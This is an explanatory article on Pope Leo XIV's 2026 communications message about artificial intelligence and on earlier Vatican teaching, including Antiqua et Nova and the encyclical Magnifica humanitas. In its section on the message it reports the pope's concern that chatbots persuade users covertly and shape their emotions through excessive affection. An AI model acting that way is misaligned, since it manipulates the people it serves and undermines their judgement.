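# Pope Leo XIV's 2026 communications message and earlier Vatican teaching on artificial intelligence

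## The 2026 message and the documents before it

Each year, the pope writes a message about the media for the Catholic Church's World Communications Day. Leo XIV chose artificial intelligence (AI) as the subject for the sixtieth, in 2026. The 2026 message, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, is dated 24 January. In it, Leo warned that systems able to imitate human speech, feeling and friendship can weaken people's thinking and crowd out their relationships. He asked companies, lawmakers, journalists and schools to ensure that such systems remain tools.

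Leo, the first pope from the United States, had then been in office for eight months. His predecessor Francis, who died in April 2025, had devoted two messages and a speech to AI and had approved a long Vatican note on the subject. All of these draw on Catholic social doctrine, the Church's body of teaching on society, work, economics and politics, which Catholics usually date from an 1891 encyclical (a formal papal letter to the whole Church). Leo issued an encyclical on AI in May 2026. Judging how much was new in January therefore means comparing a small set of texts, and the Church does not give them all the same weight.

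### A yearly message since 1967

World Communications Day originated with the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. In *Inter Mirifica* (1963), its decree on the press, film, radio and television, the Council asked every diocese to set aside one day a year for Catholics to learn their responsibilities towards the media, pray, and give money for the Church's work in the field. The Council did not ask for a papal message, but Paul VI issued one for the first celebration, on 7 May 1967, and his successors have continued the practice. In *Church and Social Communication*, Paul VI (1967) credited the new media with enriching culture and helping peoples to know one another, but worried that they press upon the mind of a person "almost overpowered by a multiplicity of contradictory appeals".

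World Communications Day is the only worldwide celebration the Second Vatican Council called for, according to Vatican Radio's *Message of Pope Benedict XVI on World Communication Day* (2010). Each year, the Vatican announces the theme on 29 September and traditionally publishes the message around 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales, patron saint of writers. Most countries celebrate the day on the Sunday before Pentecost. In 2026 that Sunday fell on 17 May, as Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) noted, so dioceses had Leo's text for almost four months before the celebration.

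The themes of the messages have changed with technology. Glatz (2025), in *World Communications Day 2025*, recalls that early messages dealt with television, cinema, video and even audio cassettes. Computers became a theme in 1990, when John Paul II (1990), in *The Christian Message in a Computer Culture*, welcomed them warmly. He gave thanks for "vast man-made artificial memories" and urged the Church to trust the young people who took to computers so readily. John Paul II (2002) was more guarded in *Internet*, where he compared the network to a Roman forum in which the best and the worst of human nature were on show. He wrote that the internet offers a great deal of knowledge but teaches no values, and that contact through a screen cannot replace the direct human contact on which preaching the Gospel depends. Benedict XVI (2011), in *Truth, Proclamation and Authenticity of Life in the Digital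 Age*, extended that last point from preaching to every level of life. Writing about social networks, he asked whether people absorbed in them would be less present to those they meet every day.

*The truth will set you free* (Francis, 2018) addressed false news. Francis wrote that false news succeeds first because it looks like real news, and then because it holds attention by playing on stereotypes and on quick emotions such as anger and anxiety. His model was the serpent in Genesis, who deceives the woman by pretending to be her friend. So two of Leo's worries in 2026, mediated contact that displaces real contact and deception that works by imitation, appeared in the series well before a pope wrote there about chatbots. AI became the theme in 2024.

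### What Leo wrote in January 2026

The 2026 message is short, about 2,000 words, with an untitled opening and three titled parts.

Leo opens with the Greek and Latin words for a person. The Greek *prósōpon* means a face, and he traces the Latin term to *per-sonare*, which evokes the sound of a voice. A person, on this account, is someone whom others can see and hear. Leo calls faces and voices sacred because God created human beings in his own image and called them to life by addressing them. AI can now simulate faces and voices, along with knowledge, responsibility, empathy and friendship, and in his view this affects human relationships as well as the supply of information. He calls the challenge "not technological, but anthropological" because it concerns what human beings are and whether they will protect their humanity.

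The part headed "Do not renounce your ability to think" begins with social media. Platforms profit from attention, so their algorithms reward fast emotional reactions and penalise the slower work of understanding, and they sort people into groups that agree and get angry together. Leo thinks uncritical reliance on AI makes this worse. People treat it as an all-knowing "friend" or an "oracle", and may lose the ability to think by avoiding the effort. He sees a similar risk in the arts, where products labelled "Powered by AI" could replace much of the creative industry while masterpieces of music, art and literature become training material for machines. He accepts that AI can help with communication tasks but objects to handing over one's imagination and judgement, which he likens to burying the talents one has received, an allusion to a parable in the Gospel of Matthew.

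Leo then turns to simulation, under the heading "To be or to pretend to be". Users scrolling through a feed often cannot tell people from automated accounts. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, adapt to each user and imitate feeling, and he calls them surprisingly effective at covert persuasion. Because they are excessively "affectionate" and always available, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states". People who turn to them in place of other people see only themselves reflected and miss the experience of dealing with someone different. Leo also lists the biases that models absorb from their builders and data, the fabricated scenes and stolen voices that make fiction hard to tell from fact, and the errors of systems that present a statistical probability as knowledge. He complains that fewer reporters now gather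 and check information where events happen, which leaves more room for disinformation.

"A possible alliance", the last and longest part, is about remedies. Leo observes that a handful of companies are behind these systems, and he alludes to *Time* magazine's choice of the "architects" of AI as its Person of the Year for 2025. He worries that those who hold such concentrated control could influence behaviour and even rewrite history, including the Church's, without most people noticing. He wants people to guide innovation rather than stop it, so that the tools become allies, and he bases this alliance on responsibility, cooperation and education.

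He gives responsibility the most space because he assigns it group by group. He says those who run platforms should weigh the common good alongside profit, and developers should be open about their design principles and how they moderate their systems. Legislators and international regulators should protect human dignity, for example through rules that keep people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. Media companies should label AI-generated content clearly and should not put a few more seconds of attention ahead of the search for truth. On cooperation, he says briefly that no sector can manage the task alone. On education, he asks for media, information and AI literacy at every level of schooling and for older and marginalised adults, so that people treat AI systems as tools, check the sources the systems give, and protect their own image and voice from fraud and deepfakes (fabricated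 pictures or recordings that pass for real).

### The documents around it

The oldest text in the set is *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical of 15 May 1891 on capital, labour and the condition of workers, addressed to the world's Catholic bishops. Industrial wage labour had produced great wealth and misery, and Leo XIII wanted to set out what owners, workers and the state owed one another. He defended private property against the socialists, but sided with workers against employers on living wages and the right to form associations.

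Francis took up AI in two messages less than six weeks apart. The first was for the World Day of Peace, which the Church keeps on 1 January and for which the pope also writes a yearly message. Francis addressed *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023) to heads of state and government, religious leaders and civil society as well as Catholics. The Vatican released it on 14 December 2023. It has eight sections, and its topics include privacy, prejudice, human dignity and education, according to *World Day of Peace 2024* by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a department of the Vatican's central administration. The most political proposal was a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. The Vatican's own news report, *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI* (Zengarini, 2023), opens with that proposal.

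The second document, Francis's 2024 message *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, is the closest to Leo's because Francis wrote it for the same observance. In it, dated 24 January 2024, he says that the changes under way affect everyone, whether or not they work in the media. He asks how people can remain fully human while machines take over the handling of information. His answer is a "wisdom of the heart", the capacity to hold together knowledge, feeling, decisions and their consequences, which he says machines cannot supply. He renews the appeal for a treaty, mentions that he has been the subject of deepfakes, and finishes with eleven questions, including how to make algorithms more transparent and how to make the technology accessible to developing countries.

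On 14 June 2024, Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. Speaking about AI in Borgo Egnazia, in southern Italy, he tailored his appeal to leaders who could pass laws and buy weapons. He urged them to keep decisions under human control and to ban weapons that select and kill their targets by themselves.

His next message for World Communications Day, *Share with gentleness the hope that is in your hearts* (Francis, 2025), does not name artificial intelligence. It is about hope and the need to "disarm" communication by ridding it of aggression. Francis criticised digital systems that profile people for the market and scatter their attention, deplored the concentration of an unprecedented mass of data in a few centres of power, and told communicators never to forget other people's faces. He was still interested in AI, since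 ten days earlier he had approved what was then the longest Vatican text on the subject.

That text is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (the Note), dated 28 January 2025. Two dicasteries issued it jointly, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, and the prefect and a secretary of each signed it. They wrote it mainly for those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped others would read it too. In 117 numbered paragraphs, the Note compares what engineers call intelligence with what Christian philosophy has meant by the word, then discusses ten areas, from labour and health care to warfare and the temptation to treat AI as a substitute for God. None of the other texts from Francis's pontificate attempts a full argument about the nature of intelligence.

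Leo became pope on 8 May 2025. Two days later, in a short passage of his address to the College of Cardinals, he linked his choice of name to *Rerum novarum* and the challenges of AI. He stated his programme in this speech more than he argued for it. The 2026 message was his first for World Communications Day.

Leo signed the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Two days later, parishes marked the World Communications Day for which he had written his January message. The Vatican published the encyclical on 25 May. It has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse (2026), and about 42,000 words, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First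 Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026), making it about twenty times as long as the January message. Scientists, engineers, policymakers, educators and parents took part in the consultations behind it, according to The Record's *Protect and preserve human dignity in the age of AI*. Leo attended the presentation in the Vatican's Synod Hall, as did Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Leo's invitation is addressed to "all members of the Church and of the human family", according to the event page in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas*.

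| Date | Document | Author | Kind of text | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May 1891 | *Rerum novarum* | Leo XIII | Encyclical | The world's Catholic bishops |
| 14 December 2023 (release) | World Day of Peace message for 2024 | Francis | Annual message | Political, religious and civic leaders; the public |
| 24 January 2024 | The 2024 message | Francis | Annual message | Media workers and the public |
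| 14 June 2024 | Speech to the G7 | Francis | Address | Heads of government |
| 28 January 2025 | *Antiqua et nova* (the Note) | Two dicasteries, with Francis's approval | Note | Parents, teachers, pastors, bishops |
| 10 May 2025 | Address to the cardinals | Leo XIV | Address | College of Cardinals |
| 24 January 2026 | The 2026 message | Leo XIV | Annual message | Media workers, companies, lawmakers, the public |
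| 15 May 2026 (signature) | *Magnifica humanitas* (the encyclical) | Leo XIV | Encyclical | The whole Church and everyone else |

### How much weight each text carries

Catholics use the word "magisterium" for both the teaching authority of the pope and bishops and the body of teaching they issue with it. Those teachings carry different degrees of authority. Solemn definitions of doctrine, for which the Church claims infallibility, rank highest, and the table contains none. *Lumen gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, sets a looser standard for a pope's ordinary teaching. It says Catholics owe such teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", in line with the pope's intention, which they can judge from the character of the document, how often he repeats a doctrine and how he words it.

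An encyclical is the most authoritative type of document discussed here. In *Humani generis* (1950), Pius XII rejected the idea that Catholics may disregard encyclicals because popes do not use their supreme authority in them. A pope who has settled a point in an encyclical normally expects bishops and theologians to start from it.

The Note is a harder case because the pope is not its author. Under *Donum veritatis* (1990), the Vatican doctrinal office's instruction on the work of theologians, documents from that office that the pope expressly approves share in his ordinary magisterium. At the end of the Note, the four signatories record that Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. This is the usual formula, without the words "in specific form" that a pope uses to make a department's text his own act. The Note therefore has papal backing but remains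 the work of two dicasteries.

None of these texts sets a special rule for annual messages. Popes sign these messages themselves, whereas the Note has only a pope's approval, but they write them for an occasion and fill them with advice on current affairs, so the messages rank well below an encyclical. Whether the 2026 message outranks the Note is less clear and probably depends on the sentence. When Leo writes that human beings bear the image of God, he repeats settled doctrine that would bind Catholics without his message. His remarks on how well chatbots persuade people are factual claims and should be judged on the evidence. His proposals for regulation fall somewhere between the two. *Donum veritatis* allows for such cases, in which Church authorities apply principles to changing circumstances and may misjudge some of the facts. The speeches to the G7 and to the cardinals carry even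 less formal weight, though either may show a pope's thinking better than a longer text does.

The Council counted repetition among the signs of a pope's intention, so continuity between the documents matters to their authority as well as to the history of ideas. A point that Francis made in 2024, the two dicasteries argued in 2025 and Leo took up again in 2026 has a stronger claim on Catholics than it would if it appeared in only one of those texts. An idea that first appeared in the 2026 message initially had only the authority of an annual message, though Leo had the chance to restate it in an encyclical four months later.

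## What continuity means, and how the documents cite one another

Whether Leo's January message continued Francis's teaching depends on which kind of continuity is meant. A pope can cite an earlier document, start from the same premises about God and human beings, reach the same judgements about a technology, or ask for the same remedies. Papal texts usually do all of these, but the documents on AI often do only some, so a single verdict of "continuous" or "new" would hide most of the differences.

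### Citation, premises, judgements and remedies

The clearest case is the binding treaty on AI, Francis's main political remedy, which he requested in both his peace message and his 2024 message. A year later, the Vatican's Note, issued by two dicasteries, cited the peace message in more than a dozen footnotes. The Note shares his premises and most of his judgements, including his warning about automation that enriches a few and impoverishes many, his advice on critical thinking in schools and his objections to autonomous weapons, but it does not ask for the treaty. Instead, it refers to "regulatory frameworks" that keep companies accountable, and to users, families, governments and international organisations each acting "at their proper levels".

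Judgements can also carry over without a citation. Francis told the G7 that technology "always includes the worldview of those who invented and developed it". The Note repeated the point, extended it to owners, users and regulators, and cited the speech in a footnote. In the 2026 message, Leo XIV wrote that AI models are shaped by "the worldview of those who build them", without citing a source.

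Popes who share premises may still judge a technology differently. John Paul II and Leo both believed that God made human beings in his image. In 1990 John Paul II gave thanks for the artificial memories of computers, while Leo's 2026 message lists "an archive of every memory" among the things that people naively take AI to be. They were writing about different machines, and Leo had seen how people used them.

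The remedies are the easiest part of the teaching to share, even with people who reject its premises. Leo wants schools to teach media, information and AI literacy, and notes that some civil institutions already promote it. An education ministry can adopt that programme without taking a view on whether God called human beings to life. The dicasteries also drew on secular work, quoting guidance from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, on whether students can safely rely on a machine for basic thinking.

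Citations are the easiest of the four to check but the least informative, since an author can cite a text and ignore its main proposal. Shared premises are not very informative either, because any two popes will share most of them. Judgements and remedies are therefore better places to look for differences between Francis and Leo.

### How the Church explains change in its teaching

Leo explains such differences himself in *Magnifica humanitas*. He calls Leo XIII's method a "lasting paradigm", which places continuity in the method as well as the conclusions. He allows for changes of perspective that do not break with the past. In paragraph 17 he writes that AI challenges the categories of social doctrine from within, so the Church has to develop them further.

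A commentary in *Global Catholic*, *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), gives two examples of what "from within" means in practice. In both, Leo applies an old principle to something its earlier users did not have in mind. The first is subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should not take over what smaller communities can do themselves. Catholics have traditionally used it to protect families, associations and local bodies from the state. In the encyclical, Leo applies it to corporations and digital platforms because they now decide who gets access and who is visible. The second is the universal destination of goods, the teaching that God meant the goods of the earth for everyone, which Leo extends to patents, algorithms and data.

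This way of thinking owes much to the English theologian John Henry Newman. In November 2025, Leo declared him a Doctor of the Church, a title for outstanding teachers of the faith. In *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845), Newman argued that believers come to understand an idea gradually, as they live with it and face new questions, so a later generation may state things that an earlier one never put into words. Because ideas can also decay, he proposed seven tests for telling growth from corruption, including whether the principles stay the same and whether the new teaching protects what came before it. A true development, he wrote, "illustrates, not obscures, corroborates, not corrects" the thought from which it comes.

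Benedict XVI left more room for correction. Speaking to the Roman Curia, the Vatican's central administration, on 22 December 2005, he rejected the view that the Second Vatican Council had broken with the Church's past. He said that true reform consists in a "combination of continuity and discontinuity at different levels". In his account, principles last, but the decisions that apply them to changing circumstances can change. His main example was religious freedom. Nineteenth-century popes had harshly condemned the liberalism of their day, and the Council later accepted religious freedom as a principle of the modern state. Benedict conceded that the Council had "reviewed or even corrected" some historical decisions.

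Newman treats correction as a sign of corruption, while Benedict treats it as part of reform. The two accounts are compatible only if Newman is describing doctrine and Benedict is describing its application. On this reading, the premises of the documents on AI are doctrine and most of the remedies are application. The judgements fall between the two and are the hardest to classify.

### What would count as a break

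One objection to separating principles from their applications is that almost any reversal would then count as continuous. Whenever a teaching changes, its defenders can say that only an application changed and state the principle so generally that it survives.

The Church's history with slavery shows that continuity of premises, even when real, can tell us little about what the Church taught people to do. According to the *Global Catholic* commentary, Leo acknowledges in the encyclical's passage on exploited labour behind AI that the Church was very slow to condemn slavery and that the papacy long tolerated or legitimised forms of subjugation. He asks forgiveness for this. A defender of continuity could reply that the Church always believed in human dignity but failed to see that it ruled out slavery. Perhaps so, but then the same belief coexisted for centuries with slavery and later with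 its condemnation, so it cannot by itself have settled which was right.

The commentary also calls Leo's parallel with Leo XIII "a claim at once of continuity and of rupture". That description rules out very little without a statement of what continued and what broke. Its author expects readers to see the Note "retrospectively" as the intellectual foundation of the encyclical. This hindsight makes earlier texts look like steps towards the latest one, and makes it easy to forget proposals that led nowhere, such as the treaty in the Note's case.

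The objection is much weaker if one can say in advance what would count as a break, and the Vatican's Note is specific enough to allow this. It states that only a human being, never a machine, is a moral agent. It also states that a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and applies this to the unborn, the unconscious and older people who are suffering. The main text says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which leaves room for progress. But a footnote adds that even a future system that appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", so no level of performance would change the Note's position on what a machine is.

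A later pope who taught that a machine could bear guilt, or that good enough performance proves understanding, would be contradicting the Note rather than changing perspective. So would one who tied human dignity to ability, and he would also be breaking with far older teaching.

Judgements are more open to revision, though some leave little room for it. The dicasteries repeat Francis's statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". He allowed no exceptions, so a pope who approved weapons that make this choice would be reversing him, even if he cited new facts. A pope could revise an estimate of how well chatbots persuade people without reversing earlier teaching, because the original estimate was a claim about evidence. Preferring labels and literacy to a treaty would be a change of policy.

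By these tests, the 2026 message does not break with the premises of earlier teaching. Leo XIV writes that AI systems simulate consciousness, responsibility and empathy, and he wants people to treat them as tools. Both positions agree with the Note.

### The record in the footnotes

The table lists the main links between the documents.

| Citing document | Cited document | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
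| *Antiqua et nova* (2025) | The 2024 message | Notes 3, 40, 69, 98, 160 and 209; quotations in paragraphs 114–115 | Wisdom of the heart; the word "intelligence"; fake media |
| *Antiqua et nova* | World Day of Peace message for 2024 | More than a dozen notes | Dignity, inequality, work, education, weapons |
| *Antiqua et nova* | Speech to the G7 (2024) | More than a dozen notes | Human decisions, the worldview of developers, weapons |
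| *Antiqua et nova* | *Rerum novarum* (1891) | Notes 112 and 167 | The common good; human dignity |
| The 2026 message | None of the documents above | Its one footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa | The image of God |
| *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) | *Antiqua et nova* | Note 123, to paragraph 150 | AI at work |

Of Francis's three texts on AI from 2023 and 2024, the Vatican's Note cites the 2024 message for World Communications Day least, but those citations frame the document. Near the beginning, the dicasteries present the Note as a response to Francis's call for a renewed wisdom of the heart. They end their long comparison of human and artificial intelligence with his remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead when people apply it to machines. They mention his wisdom of the heart again when they turn to practical questions, and they quote him at length in the final pages. The peace message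 and the G7 speech supply more of the detail, especially on work and war.

In their advice on sharing content made with AI, the dicasteries also quoted an older message from the same series, Benedict XVI's for World Communications Day in 2009. It asked people not to share words and images that degrade others. Benedict wrote it before generative AI existed, but his advice applies to AI content without change.

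*Rerum novarum* has a much smaller place, with only two footnotes. One is a "cf." attached to the Second Vatican Council's definition of the common good. The other quotes Leo XIII on the human dignity that "God himself treats with great reverence", but the dicasteries took the quotation from a 1991 encyclical by John Paul II and used it to support a right to privacy. Neither footnote is in the seven paragraphs on the economy and labour, where one would expect a citation of the founding text on industrial work. There the dicasteries rely on Francis, John Paul II, John XXIII and the Council. Judging by citations alone, the Vatican's teaching on AI was only weakly linked to Leo XIII before Leo XIV took his name.

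The clearest example of continuity is a passage about work. In paragraph 67 of the Note, the dicasteries wrote that AI, despite its advertised benefits, can "deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance" and confine them to rigid and repetitive tasks. Their footnote cites a 2019 address by Francis on the common good in the digital age and *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Leo quotes the passage, and credits the Note, in paragraph 150 of *Magnifica humanitas*. The argument thus has roots in Francis's writing of 2015, and it has more authority in Leo's encyclical than it had in the Note, which came from two Vatican departments. The *Global Catholic* commentary gives the warning in nearly the same words but attributes it to the encyclical, without mentioning that Leo was quoting. Readers who know the encyclical only from such summaries would think the warning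 was new.

Both texts also cite some of the same thinkers. The Note quotes the German-American philosopher Hannah Arendt's fear that people could become slaves of their own know-how, in a footnote about students who write with AI. Leo cites her on totalitarianism and the lost distinction between fact and fiction. Both texts also cite Romano Guardini, a Catholic priest and philosopher who worried that modern people gain power faster than they learn to use it. His presence in both is weak evidence that the encyclical took him from the Note, since the source could have been *Laudato si'*, where Francis had already relied on him.

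### Leo's silence in January

The 2026 message is outside this network and does not name Francis, the Note or Leo XIII. It refers to the First Letter of John in the text, and its only footnote cites Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. Gregory taught that God, who is love, made love a feature of human nature too, so that people show their likeness to God by loving.

Part of the reason may be that a short annual message for a general audience has little room for references, and bishops and Catholic journalists would have recognised the subject without them. This doesn't fully explain their absence, because a phrase such as "as Pope Francis taught" takes up almost no space, and Francis himself had pointed back to an earlier text when he renewed his appeal for a treaty in 2024. Leo may have wanted to speak in his own voice in his first message of the series, or he and his drafters may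 have regarded these ideas as shared Vatican teaching by then, but there is no evidence in the text to settle which explanation is right.

The silence is poor evidence that Leo disagreed with Francis or wanted to set the Note aside. Less than four months later, he signed an encyclical that quotes the Note by name. An encyclical is a higher level of teaching than the Note, so he would hardly have quoted it there if he meant to distance himself from it.

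Resemblances between the documents are also not always evidence of borrowing. Leo complains that only a handful of companies control AI, and the dicasteries had made the same complaint a year earlier, but so had many newspapers, politicians and academics. His sentence about the worldview of those who build AI models is better evidence, since Francis and the dicasteries had used the word "worldview" to make the same point. Even this shared wording suggests only a common stock of Vatican phrases, and does not prove that Leo or a drafter worked directly from the Note.

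The missing citations matter less for the authority of the teaching, which depends partly on repetition and does not require footnotes. But readers of the January message have to check it against the earlier texts to find what it repeats. One example is its comparison of the digital revolution with the industrial one, which Leo XIV makes without mentioning Leo XIII, whose name he took.

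## The name Leo and the comparison with the industrial revolution

### What Leo told the cardinals

Leo XIV explained his choice of name on 10 May 2025, towards the end of a prepared address largely about continuing Francis's work. In *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, Leo XIV (2025) asked the cardinals to recommit themselves to the path of the Second Vatican Council, as Francis had described it in his 2013 programme, *Evangelii Gaudium*. He picked out six points from that document, including care for the rejected and dialogue with the modern world. He said he had taken the name Leo because he felt called to continue on this path. He had "different reasons", but the main one was that Leo XIII had addressed the social question in *Rerum novarum* during the first great industrial revolution. He said the Church now offers its social teaching in response to another industrial revolution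 and to developments in AI "that pose new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour".

That one sentence is all he said about AI in the address. He did not rank it against other problems or promise to concentrate on it. He also did not give his other reasons for choosing the name, some of which may have been personal. *Pope Leo XIV lays out vision for his papacy* (Winfield, 2025) reports that he drove out that afternoon to a sanctuary run by his own Augustinian order, and that Leo XIII had raised the sanctuary to a minor basilica.

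Reporters overstated what Leo said in that sentence. The headline of Crux's *Pope Leo says he chose name due to revolution of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives AI as the reason for the name, although Leo gave *Rerum novarum* as the main reason and mentioned AI as part of its present-day counterpart. Winfield, writing for the Associated Press, reported that he identified AI as one of the most critical matters facing humanity. A year later, when the encyclical came out, the agency's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reported that he had announced, days after his election, that AI was the biggest challenge facing humanity, apparently referring to the same speech. Semafor's *Pope Leo XIV makes the risks of AI a top priority* (2025), published six days after the address, called AI his "top priority", a phrase it took from *The New York Times*. Lamb, in *Pope Leo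 warns of ‘overly affectionate’ AI chatbots*, wrote that Leo had said soon after his election that he wanted to make AI a focus of his papacy.

Catholic commentators did something similar. Kim Daniels of Georgetown University told KQED, a California broadcaster, that Leo had explicitly said he saw himself as called to respond to the digital revolution and AI. But in the address, he felt called to the path of the Council and Francis.

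### From one sentence to a focus

The reporters got the words wrong but turned out to be right about the pope, who brought up AI again on 12 May when he met the journalists who had covered the conclave. *Meeting with Media Representatives in Rome for the Conclave* (Leo XIV, 2025) is mostly about peace, imprisoned reporters and Francis's appeal to disarm communication, and has two sentences on AI. Leo credited AI with "immense potential", asked for discernment so that it would benefit all of humanity, and added that everyone shares this responsibility according to age and role in society. He returned to shared responsibility the following January, when he gave platforms, developers, lawmakers and media companies separate duties.

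By late June he had also raised the subject with diplomats, a papal foundation for social teaching, Italy's bishops and an international gathering of legislators. In *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the Second Annual Conference* (Leo XIV, 2025), he wrote to a Rome meeting on AI, ethics and corporate governance about AI's "inherently ethical dimension" and the need to govern it responsibly. In July he appealed to a summit in Geneva for careful discernment, so that AI might become a tool for the common good (Vatican City State, *Facing Global Challenges*). He spoke at another AI conference in December.

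Leo spoke most fully about work in an interview with the journalist Elise Allen on 30 July. Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* reported his remarks when her biography of him appeared in September. Leo told her that people's dignity is closely tied to their ability to produce something and earn a living by it. He expected a shortage of decent jobs, and he described a world in which everything is automated and only a few have the means to live well as "a huge problem coming down the line". He said this was "one of the issues in the back of my mind" when he chose the name. The remark is the best evidence that he was thinking about job losses from the start, though he made it almost three months after choosing the name and described the problem as one issue among several.

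Leo's choice of AI as the subject of both a World Communications Day message and his first encyclical shows his focus on it better than the number of times he has mentioned it. A pope gives many speeches, and a sentence about AI fits easily into most of them, but he has only one World Communications Day message a year and only one first encyclical. His focus on AI became visible over the year after 10 May, but he did not pledge it on that day.

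The emphasis also varied with the audience. Leo named labour to the cardinals and talked about jobs at length to Allen, but mentioned neither to the journalists. The Vatican's *Press Release of the Dicastery for Communication* (2025) announced the theme of the 2026 message in September and introduced it with the human capacities that tools cannot replace, namely empathy, ethics and moral responsibility.

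### What Leo XIII argued

In the nineteenth century, "the social question" commonly referred to why so many wage earners lived in misery while industry made others rich, and who should do something about it. Economic liberals trusted free contracts, and socialists wanted common ownership. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII rejected both answers. He blamed the helplessness of workers on greedy employers, unchecked competition, usury, and the loss of the old guilds, which states had abolished in the previous century without providing any other protection.

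Leo XIII dealt with property first. He argued that animals live by instinct on what is in front of them, but human beings can reason about the future and so need things they can keep, including land. A labourer who saves his pay and buys a field holds "his wages under another form", so socialists who took the field would be taking his wages. Someone who cultivates land also leaves on it "the impress of his personality", and nobody else may justly enjoy the result. But owners may not use their property however they like. Following Thomas Aquinas, Leo XIII told them to treat their possessions as common when others are in need, and he wanted the law to help as many workers as possible become owners.

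On the liberal view, an employer who pays the agreed wage has done everything justice requires. Leo XIII replied in the encyclical that work has two aspects. It is personal, because a worker's strength is his own, and if that were all, he could agree to any wage or none. It is also necessary, because people must work to live. Everyone has a duty to stay alive and therefore a right to what that requires, which the poor can get only by working. Leo concluded that a wage must be enough to support a "frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", whatever the employer and worker have agreed. He considered a worker who accepts less out of need or fear to be a victim of force.

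Employers also had to leave workers time for religion and family, and not exhaust them or give them work unsuited to their age. Workers owed honest labour and had to respect their employer's property and avoid violence. Leo XIII thought the state should step in when a class suffers harm that nothing else can prevent, and go no further than the remedy requires. He thought the poor had a special claim on the state, since the rich can look after themselves. Still, he preferred to leave working hours and factory safety to boards and associations where possible.

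He thought workers' unions were the most important of these associations. He argued that people have a natural right to form them, so a government that banned them would contradict the reason for its own existence. He hoped that Catholic unions would settle disputes and keep funds for accident, sickness and old age. He hardly discussed unemployment, but he said the unions should also try to arrange "a continuous supply of work".

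Parts of the encyclical have aged badly. Leo XIII thought that women were naturally suited to work in the home, and that unequal fortunes were both unavoidable and useful to society.

### Testing the analogy

The comparison with 1891 can be expanded into roughly this argument: a new technology reorganises life, power gathers in a few hands, and those who hold it treat other people as means to their own ends, so the Church has to speak. Leo XIV did not set out the comparison as an argument when he chose the name.

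Leo XIII wrote little about technology in the encyclical. He listed industrial expansion and the discoveries of science among the causes of the conflict in his opening paragraph, then wrote about masters, workers, owners and governments. Semafor reported that he warned the industrial revolution could reduce people to "mere instruments" for making money, but he wrote that "men of greed" do this. A pope who takes Leo XIII as his model should therefore ask first who is using a machine, on whom and on what terms.

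The two popes also wrote at different stages of the changes they described. When Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, English cotton mills had been running since the 1770s and Marx and Engels had published the *Communist Manifesto* 43 years earlier, so the encyclical came well after the dawn of the industrial age, where Winfield places it. Leo XIII was describing harm that anyone could see. Leo XIV published his January message little more than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of what he told Allen about jobs was a forecast. Speaking early gives people more time to act, but the history of industry does not support the forecast by itself, because employment grew over the long run even though mechanisation ruined many trades. Anyone who expects AI to leave large numbers of people without work needs reasons beyond the analogy to think that this revolution will differ from the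 first.

The comparison with 1891 holds better for the concentration of wealth and power than for the position of workers. Leo XIII complained that a small number of very rich men had laid on the poor "a yoke little better than that of slavery itself", and that their wealth gave them influence over governments. Leo XIV has made a similar complaint about the few companies behind AI. But the factory owners of 1891 needed workers. Leo XIII wrote that "Capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital", and he relied on this mutual need when he argued that the classes could live in harmony. It also gave workers their bargaining power, since a strike hurts an owner only if he cannot run the factory without the strikers. A strike would do much less harm to a company that can do the work with AI. Leo XIII was defending workers who were being exploited, whereas Leo XIV, in the interview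 with Allen that Catholic News Service reported, feared that people might end up "left by the wayside", which unions are less able to prevent.

The claim about treating people as means carries over most easily, because it rests on a view of human dignity and hardly depends on the technology. Leo XIII called it shameful to misuse people "as though they were things in the pursuit of gain". That applies as well to a warehouse worker whose pace is set by an algorithm as it did to a miner. It applies less neatly to the users of a platform, who are not employees and often pay nothing. The principle still applies if a company exploits their attention, but Leo XIII's main remedy, a fair wage, would not solve the problem.

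The last step needs an extra premise, because a serious social problem is not automatically the Church's business. Leo XIII's premise was that class conflict was a moral and religious matter, and that all human effort would be "vain" if it left out the Church, even though states, employers and workers also had to do their part. Leo XIV claims less, telling the cardinals that the Church "offers to everyone" its social teaching and writing in January that Catholics "can and must contribute" to a literacy effort that some civil institutions had already begun. This position is easier to defend to people who are not Catholic, but it makes the Church one contributor among many, whereas Leo XIII considered it indispensable.

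### Work in the January message

The 2026 message mentions the industrial revolution once, in a sentence about education. Leo XIV writes that people needed basic literacy to respond to the new developments of the industrial revolution, and that the digital revolution requires digital literacy, along with humanistic and cultural education. He says people should learn how algorithms shape their view of reality, how biases work, and why certain content appears in their feeds. They should also learn about the economic models behind AI "and how they might change".

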